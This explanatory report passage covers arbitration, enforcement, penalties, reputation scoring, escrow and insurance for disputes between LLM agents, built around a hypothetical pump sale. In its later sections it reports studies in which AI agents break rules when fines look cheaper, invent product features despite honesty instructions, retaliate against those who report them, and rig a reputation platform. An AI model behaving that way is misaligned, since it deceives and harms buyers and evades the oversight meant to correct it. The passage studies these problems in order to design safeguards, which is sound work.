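The parties see the summaries but not the AI's analysis or draft award, so they can correct a misread invoice but not a bad inference from it. They also cannot tell how much of the final award the arbitrator wrote.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors. The AAA trained the system on its past construction awards and trains arbitrators to review the AI's work. But an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may approve it without considering a different answer.

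The AAA reports that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost 35% to 45% less. It gives no figures for accuracy or for how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome. A useful test would have a second arbitrator decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's work.

The clinic could not use the service, because a sale of pumps is not a construction dispute.

### Terms attached to a payment

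Before an arbitrator can apply a contract, the parties have to establish which terms they agreed to. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) in June 2026 to make this easier for agents. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes LCP as a free, open standard for finding the terms of a deal and proving them later. The parties still write their own terms, which can include the governing law and the procedure for disputes.

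For the pump order, the supplier would publish its terms and quote a hash of them. The clinic's buying agent would retrieve the terms, check them against the hash and decide whether to go ahead. If it went ahead, the payment record would include the hash, and each company would keep a copy of the terms. If the supplier later produced a version limiting its liability to $100, that version's hash would not match the one in the payment record.

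This protects the supplier as much as the clinic. If the original terms included the $100 limit, the supplier could prove that the clinic's agent had received them before paying. LCP cannot show that the agent understood the limit or had authority to accept it. The clinic should therefore state in the agent's mandate which terms it must refuse.

The founding contributors to the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) include Google, IBM, the stablecoin company Circle and the retailer Wayfair, but the AAA's launch statement gives no number of transactions. For small, frequent deals, LCP's advisory *Level 4* documentation suggests checking the delivery before or around payment, because a dispute afterwards would cost too much.

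The AAA acknowledges that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable".

### When a court will enforce an award

In the US, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes written agreements to arbitrate binding in most commercial contracts. The winner can ask a court to confirm the award, which then has the force of a court judgment. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in its member countries to recognise most awards made abroad. The Convention would matter if the supplier were in another country, but a dispute between two US companies would normally fall under the Act alone.

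Legal Context Protocol's documentation presents AAA awards as enforceable in more than 170 countries under the Convention. That is broadly right, but courts can refuse in some circumstances:

| Problem | Federal Arbitration Act | New York Convention |
|---|---|---|
| No valid agreement to arbitrate | No duty to arbitrate | Ground for refusal |
| No proper notice or chance to be heard | Ground for setting aside if it unfairly harmed a party | Ground for refusal |
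| Biased arbitrator | "Evident partiality" is a ground for setting aside | May fall under public policy or agreed procedure |
| Ruling outside the arbitrator's powers | Ground for setting aside | Ground for refusal |
| Ordinary mistake of fact or law | Not a ground | Not a ground |

An arbitrator's accuracy is especially important because of the last row. If an arbitrator misread 230 volts as 120, the clinic would probably be bound by the result. The US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that parties cannot add grounds for review under the Act by contract. They can agree on a private appeal instead, but if they haven't done so before the dispute, the loser has to persuade the winner to accept one.

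A Quebec case shows that a court can excuse a legal error and still reject an award that relied on AI. In August 2025, an arbitrator ruled for a health authority in a dispute with a clinic. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reported that the award cited court decisions an AI tool had invented. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

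According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court rejected the argument that the arbitrator had misapplied the law, because even a serious legal error was not a ground for annulment. It annulled the award because the process had been unfair. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the problem was reliance on authorities that did not exist, not the use of AI itself. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the decision as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. The decision does not bind US courts, but it suggests that a human signature will not protect an award from annulment if the arbitrator has not checked the AI's work.

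### Consent and a fair procedure

An LLM agent can probably bind its principal to arbitrate. US law lets electronic agents form contracts, and an arbitration clause is usually one term among many. It is less clear whether the agent had authority to accept that clause. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question about people in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017). Kentucky's highest court had ruled that someone acting under a power of attorney could not agree to arbitration unless the document specifically said so. The Supreme Court struck down this rule because it treated arbitration agreements worse than other contracts.

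A state would therefore have trouble requiring special permission only when an AI agent agrees to arbitrate. The clinic could still put a limit in its mandate, such as "accept no arbitration outside the United States". Like a spending limit, this would protect the clinic best if the supplier could see it.

Notice of a claim has to reach someone who can respond. If the supplier sent its claim only to the agent instance that placed the order, and that instance ended minutes after ordering, the clinic could argue that it never received proper notice. The parties can avoid this by naming an address that a person monitors. They can also agree to short deadlines, but a four-hour deadline that expired overnight would likely be challenged.

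Parties can have a chance to be heard without an in-person hearing, and businesses often agree to arbitrate from documents alone. Problems arise when the system cannot accept relevant evidence. Suppose an AI arbitrator accepted only the delivery record, which wrongly gave the voltage as 120, and rejected the clinic's photograph of the label. A court could then set the award aside, because refusing to hear important evidence is one of the Act's grounds for doing so.

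Neutrality is harder to assess for software than for a person. A human arbitrator can disclose that the supplier is a former client. An AI arbitrator might run on the same model as the supplier's sales agent, or belong to a marketplace that earns a fee on each sale. The company running it would have to disclose such connections. A shared model does not prove bias, but the clinic should know about it before agreeing to use the arbitrator.

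### Whether software can make an award

Neither the Federal Arbitration Act nor the New York Convention defines "arbitrator", which arguably leaves businesses free to choose any decision-maker, including a program. But the Act gives arbitrators powers, such as summoning witnesses, that Congress plainly expected people to exercise. Some countries settle the question by statute. France, for example, requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons.

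The AAA avoids this uncertainty by having a person issue every award. But a court could decide that rulings by ADRP's AI panels were not awards, in which case the winner could not use the quick confirmation procedure.

The ruling might still have some legal effect. Two companies can agree that a price will depend on a published index or an engineer's measurement, and they could similarly agree that a refund will depend on a program's output. If the supplier then refused to pay the refund, the clinic could sue for breach of contract. Suing would be slower than confirming an award, and the court might look more closely at whether the program had worked as agreed.

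### Consumers and injured outsiders

Two businesses can choose a fast, rough procedure because both can weigh the risk. A consumer whose shopping agent accepts a seller's standard terms may not know that they include an arbitration clause. US courts generally enforce such clauses if the consumer had reasonable notice and the terms are not grossly unfair. Courts developed the notice test by asking what a person would have seen on a screen. They will have to decide whether a consumer has reasonable notice if their agent retrieved the terms.

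European consumers have more protection. EU law treats some compulsory arbitration clauses in consumer contracts as potentially unfair. The GDPR gives individuals a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal effects on them. The AI Act lists certain AI systems for applying the law in arbitration as high-risk. Once the Act's requirements for these systems take effect, their makers will have to meet them, including those on logs.

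A patient injured by one of the pumps has usually not agreed to arbitration. An arbitration clause between the clinic and the supplier would not normally stop the patient from suing either company in court, and a private ruling that the pump met its specification would not bind the patient. A marketplace's arbitration scheme can therefore settle only disputes between its members.

### Private rulings and public precedent

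Private rulings make most sense when the dispute is small and its answer depends on a simple fact. They are quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and businesses may also choose them to keep their prices and their agents' instructions confidential. When the supplier is abroad, an arbitral award can be easier to enforce than a court judgment, because the New York Convention, which covers awards, has more members than any treaty on judgments.

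But confidentiality can hide a repeated problem. If the sales agent gave the same false voltage to 50 customers, the supplier could lose 50 private cases without the next customer hearing about any of them. A public judgment would warn that customer. Courts can also compel evidence from outsiders more easily than arbitrators can, and a higher court can correct a legal mistake. When one AI system decides thousands of cases, it could repeat an uncorrected mistake in all of them.

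Courts also settle questions that no single contract can, such as whether an agent's statement can override a data sheet and whether a principal is bound by terms that only its agent has read. A private award answers these questions only for the two parties, while a precedent also guides companies that have not yet had a dispute. Arbitrators can publish their reasoning without naming the parties, but other arbitrators and courts are free to ignore that reasoning.

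A marketplace could combine the two systems by sending factual disputes to a quick private procedure and letting either party take a new legal question to court. It would have to stop a wealthy supplier from presenting every dispute as a new legal question, perhaps by making whichever company takes an $8,000 claim to court pay both sides' costs.

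## Penalties, reputation and compensation after a ruling

Suppose the arbitrator orders the supplier to refund the clinic's $8,000. The refund compensates the clinic, but the sales agent may keep quoting the same false voltage to other customers until someone suspends or repairs it. The supplier will take more care in future only if it faces a penalty larger than what it saves by being careless. An arbitrator can usually order only what the contract allows, so the contract or a marketplace's rules must provide for most of these measures.

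### Whom a penalty reaches

An agent instance may have ended minutes after answering the clinic, so dismissing it may have no effect, and the supplier pays any fine. A penalty therefore has to apply to something that outlasts the instance, such as the agent's instructions, its permission to trade, or the supplier's money and reputation.

| Measure | Acts on | Result after the pump order |
|---|---|---|
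| Suspending credentials or permissions | Every instance of the sales agent | Stops further false promises |
| Repairing the agent | The agent, through the supplier or the model's developer | Removes the cause of the error |
| Forfeiting a deposit | The supplier | Makes carelessness expensive, and can help fund the refund |
| Lowering a reputation score | The supplier, through lost sales | Warns other buyers |
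| Excluding the operator | The supplier and all its agents | Ends its trade on the marketplace |
| Paying a refund or claim | The supplier or an insurer | Compensates the clinic but leaves the agent unchanged |

Suspension is the fastest penalty. The marketplace revokes the sales agent's credential, so that buyers' software rejects its messages, and the marketplace also freezes payments for orders still in transit. It has to suspend every instance of the product, since any of them may repeat the error. A narrower restriction, such as barring the agent from selling electrical equipment, would let the supplier keep selling bandages. On the open internet, nobody can suspend the agent for everyone, and each buyer can only refuse to deal with it.

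Before lifting the suspension, the marketplace could require a repair. If the catalogue was wrong, the supplier corrects the entry. If the agent misread a correct catalogue, the supplier can have ordinary code copy the voltage from the catalogue into each answer, then test the agent on old customer questions. Only the developer can retrain the underlying model. Exclusion makes sense for an operator that keeps cheating or refuses to make repairs. However, it also stops the operator's honest business, and the owners may return under a new company name.

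Software can also block a harmful action before it takes effect. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a simulated town where ten agents could work, vote, steal, punch, intimidate and burn buildings. In eight runs where software refused every criminal action, the agents attempted 124 crimes and completed none. But such a filter stops only the actions someone has listed. In one run that allowed a limited number of intimidations, the agents used up the quota and turned to punching. A false voltage would get past the filter because it arrives in an ordinary message.

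### Deposits and the deterrence sum

A marketplace can require each seller to pay a deposit before trading. After a ruling against the seller, the marketplace takes some or all of the deposit, and the seller must replace the money before trading again. In Hu and colleagues' design, a program on the shared ledger takes the deposit, and an agent can lose it for failing to submit records as well as for breaking a rule. Without a penalty for missing records, a supplier might lose less money by withholding a damaging log than by handing it over.

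Let G be what an operator gains by cheating, p the chance that it gets caught, and L what it then loses. Cheating does not pay if

p × L > G

Suppose the supplier could gain $500 by knowingly shipping the wrong pumps, with a 25% chance of detection. Then L must exceed $500 / 0.25 = $2,000. If the supplier also has to return the $500 when caught, a deposit of just over $1,500 is enough.

The chance of detection depends on complaints as well as on proof. If a third of cheated buyers complain and arbitrators uphold three quarters of their claims, the chance is 25%. If two thirds complained, it would be 50%, and the necessary loss would fall to $1,000. A marketplace that makes complaining easier can therefore require smaller deposits. Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report crimes from anywhere instead of only at the police station, and where signed records supplied the proof, reports rose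 from 4 to 33 per 100 crimes.

One deposit also cannot safely back many sales at once. If the same $2,000 covers 100 open orders, an operator that cheats on all of them gains $50,000. The deposit therefore has to grow with the value of open orders, which ties up honest sellers' money too. This calculation also assumes that the operator knows it is cheating. A supplier with an error in its catalogue isn't weighing gains against losses, though a deposit gives it a reason to check for errors.

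### Whether penalties change what LLM agents do

A deterrence sum may influence the supplier, but it is less clear whether it will influence the supplier's agent. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies, agents could report crimes, and a proven report reduced the offender's Influence, a score that affected its pay. Of 57 sanctions, 49 were followed by another crime by the same agent, typically one simulated hour later. Agents also committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them.

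A single agent, Anchor, received 54 of the sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. It had instructions to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. The penalty was also too small. The researchers roughly estimated that an offender gained 80 points of Influence from an intimidation and lost 210 from a proven report, but victims reported only about a third of crimes. Even with near-certain proof, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the gain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a larger penalty.

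The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it came from signed records. They may have committed fewer with signed records because punishment was certain, or only because they were told in the prompt that "a reported crime is always proven". All the agents ran on the same Grok model, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues were testing a record-keeping system they had designed themselves.

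A fine on a company can make its agent less likely to follow the rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 models a purchasing job and a regulation that required certified suppliers for orders over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten models always complied. Adding an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine lowered compliance in seven of the 12. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

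Obeying the rule cost $2,400 more, so accepting a small chance of a $2,400 fine was cheaper. These models seem to have treated the fine as a price. With a softer wording of the rule and the same small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but learning that a peer had been fined raised this to 92%. Under the same conditions, an urgent deadline lowered every model's compliance to 9% or below. Each percentage comes from no more than 25 trials, so small differences mean little. For models like Gemini 3 Flash, Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave the size of the fine out of the agent's instructions.

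Simpler games give mixed results. When people pay into a shared fund, letting them punish low contributors usually raises contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment did not have the same effect on LLM agents. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents instructed to cooperate reluctantly changed their behaviour after punishment if the researchers set its cost high enough. But those instructions already described someone who gives in to punishment, so the agents may have just been following them.

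A penalty can probably affect an agent only if it appears in the text the agent works from. In the design described in *Institutional AI* (2026), each agent receives a notice every round with its status, such as "under review" or "penalised", and guidance on how to recover.

### How a reputation score works

Buyers can use a reputation score to see how a seller has behaved, and a seller that behaves badly loses future sales. Hu and colleagues base their score on an agent's completion rate, timeliness, contribution of resources and the consistency of its records. They combine a prior belief about the agent with new evidence and give older evidence less weight, but they do not test the score in their experiments.

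A common way to do this is to count good sales, a, and bad sales, b. The score is a / (a + b). After each month, the marketplace multiplies the old counts by a discount, d, and adds the new ones:

- new a = d × old a + good sales this month
- new b = d × old b + bad sales this month

Suppose every seller starts as if it had made eight good sales and two bad ones, for a score of 0.8. The pump supplier then makes ten sales and gets the voltage wrong in five. With d = 0.5, a becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and b becomes 1 + 5 = 6, so the score falls to 9/15, or 0.6. Without discounting it would be 13/20, or 0.65. Discounting helps the score adjust faster when a supplier changes the model behind its agent, but it also lets a dishonest seller wait until its past bad sales count for little.

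Collusion can raise the score faster. Ten fake purchases by friends of the supplier would lift it from 9/15 to 19/25, or 0.76. The marketplace could make this fraud cost more by counting only ratings from paid sales and weighting them by price. Hu and colleagues would take the deposit of an agent that gives dishonest feedback and lower that agent's reputation, but someone has to detect the dishonesty.

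A seller with a score of 0.6 can also return to 0.8 by registering again. Starting newcomers near zero removes that incentive, but honest newcomers then have to sell cheaply until they build up a record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in 2001 that some distrust of newcomers is an unavoidable drawback of letting people change pseudonyms easily.

### False complaints and dishonest hosts

Complaints are unreliable evidence even without fraud, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a score for marketplaces that cannot check sellers' claims. The score, r, runs from 0 to 1, recovers a little each round and falls when complaints arrive:

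new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the level of complaints allowed without penalty, ρ is the speed of recovery and c is the strength of the penalty. The λ term penalizes high-scoring sellers more harshly, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely and so report fewer of its lies.

The threshold τ can keep mistaken complaints from lowering an honest seller's score. Suppose ρ = 0.05, c = 0.5 and 5% of an honest seller's customers complain by mistake. If the marketplace penalised every complaint equally, the seller's score would settle at 1 − (0.5 × 0.05 / 0.05) = 0.5, or two and a half stars out of five. With τ at 0.075, close to the value Yang and colleagues use, the seller loses nothing. With their λ of 3.6, a seller at 0.8 who drew complaints from 17.5% of buyers would drop to about 0.62 in one round.

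Yang and colleagues tested this on LLM merchants that wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. The penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of dishonest merchants with low ratings, whether or not those merchants changed their behavior. The merchants became much more honest only when the software also prompted them, after each fall in score, to reconsider what might have caused it. Explaining the reputation rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction.

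Whoever manages the reputation scores can also abuse them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the platform. When the host cheated, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its agents. When the other organisations checked each record for themselves, none of the 55 false reports succeeded. The researchers scripted the cheating and did not test two organisations colluding against the third.

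### Correcting agents while they run

A ruling that takes a day is too slow for agents that interact every second. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), describes software that detects and corrects bad behaviour as it develops:

1. It records each agent's actions in a tamper-evident log.
2. It adds up how far a warning sign, such as the length of a queue, exceeds its normal level, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.
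3. It traces the actions that led to the alarm and divides responsibility among the agents, giving actions closer to the problem more weight.
4. It lowers the rewards of the agents most responsible. Repeat offenders get a patch, a piece of software that blocks actions that break the rule. If agents seem to be colluding, it restricts communication between them.

The total in step 2 is S = max(0, previous S + Z − μ − δ), where Z is the current reading, μ is the normal level and δ is an allowance for random variation. Suppose the normal queue is 10, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 6. Four readings of 13 in a row then give totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and only the fourth raises the alarm because its total exceeds the threshold.

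Alqithami tested the software in two simulated games. In one, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and greedy requests broke the rule. In the other, agents broke the rule by contributing too little to a common fund. The main tests used 10 to 100 agents, up to 10% of them rogue, in 87,480 runs. Compared with agents trained by a standard method, the software reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, with a median reduction of 11.9% and little change in total reward. Its first alarm came a median of 71 steps after the rogue agents started. When 10% of agents were rogue, it ranked a rogue agent as most responsible 97% of the time, excluding cases where it produced no score.

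Most of the benefit came from repair patches. With 50 agents sharing a resource, the full system reduced the violation rate from 75.4% to 62.6%, and patches alone reduced it to 62.7%. Lower rewards alone left the rate at 75.4%, which undercuts the paper's claim that local penalties are sufficient. The advantage also shrank in larger groups, to 1.5% with 500 agents and no rogue agents.

Alqithami also derives an upper limit on the long-run violation rate:

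αH / (λH − g)

Here α is the false-alarm rate, H the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ the penalty per step and g the attacker's maximum gain. As in the deterrence sum, the total penalty λH has to exceed the gain. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 25-step penalties, λH has to exceed g by more than 1.25 for the limit to fall below 100%, so a penalty only slightly larger than the gain provides no guarantee.

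The agents in these games learned by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward. A deployed LLM agent usually does not learn this way from each transaction, so lowering a number in its record may have even less effect. A patch is easier to transfer to deployed agents, because the clinic could block any order that lacks a data sheet, whichever model runs its buying agent.

### Escrow, collateral and claims

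None of these measures guarantees the clinic its money. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which arranges compensation before the work starts. If the buyer can check the result before paying, escrow is enough. If money has to leave the buyer's control before the buyer can check the result, an underwriter can agree to cover any loss for a premium, and may require the seller to put up collateral.

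Suppose the supplier wants its $8,000 before it ships the pumps. Adapted to this sale, the standard would work as follows:

1. The clinic and the supplier sign an agreement with the specification, the deadline and the method of checking the delivery.
2. An underwriter estimates the risk and quotes a premium and an amount of collateral.
3. The clinic pays the premium and the supplier locks up the collateral. If either refuses, the sale can go ahead only if a person at the clinic accepts the whole risk.
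4. The supplier receives the $8,000 and ships the pumps.
5. An evaluator compares the pumps with the agreement. If they run on 120 volts, the supplier gets its collateral back. If they don't, the supplier forfeits it, and the underwriter pays the clinic's claim up to the agreed limit.

In Hua and colleagues' example of a pricing rule, the premium is

p̂ × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

where p̂ is the estimated chance of failure, M the money at risk, D the collateral and λ the underwriter's margin. If the underwriter puts the risk at 10%, asks for $2,000 in collateral and adds a 20% margin, the premium is 0.10 × $6,000 × 1.2 = $720. A clinic that agreed with the estimate would expect to lose $800 without cover and might buy it. One that put the risk at 5% would expect to lose $400 and decline.

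Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. The table shows the results when the underwriter knew each seller's true risk:

| Underwriter's margin | Transactions where the user chose cover | Reduction in users' losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.6% | 61% |
| 100% | 12.6% | 24% |

With no margin, the underwriter finished 1,412 below zero. The pricing rule should have made it break even on average, so this loss was bad luck, but a real underwriter needs a margin to survive such losses. Collateral also prevented 12% to 23% of failures across the margins tested, partly because some risky sellers refused to post it and their deals fell through.

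High uptake of cover was a poor sign of the underwriter's financial health. When the underwriter missed every risky transaction, premiums became so cheap that users chose cover 82% of the time, and the underwriter ended 67,483 below zero.

The reductions in losses exclude the premiums users paid, so they overstate users' savings. The simulation also assumed that everyone learned the true outcome of each job. In practice, a disputed claim would need evidence and a decision, and an underwriter that profits by refusing claims should not make that decision.

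### Insurance and correlated failures

Some insurers sell companies cover for AI mistakes. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Cover depends on how well the tool worked at the start. If the sales agent had always got one voltage in 20 wrong, its false answer to the clinic might not count as a fall in performance.

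General liability insurance is unlikely to reimburse the price of unsuitable pumps, because it mainly covers injuries and damage to other property. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has also offered optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI.

Agents that share a model are harder to insure because they can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an $8,000 loss. It pays $80,000 a year on average. If the failures are independent, total claims will almost never exceed $200,000 in a year. If all 1,000 agents run on one model and always fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $8 million in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs at least 40 times as much money in reserve.

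Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which agents built on the same model made correlated choices, so one poor decision tended to recur across many of them. Hua and colleagues simulated each failure as independent of the others, so their simulation does not show whether an underwriter would survive a faulty model update.

An insurer could limit how many of its customers use the same model, but a supplier can switch models overnight. The insurer could also cap the total it pays for any one model's failure. A $2 million cap would keep the insurer in this example solvent, but the clinic would recover only $2,000 of its $8,000.
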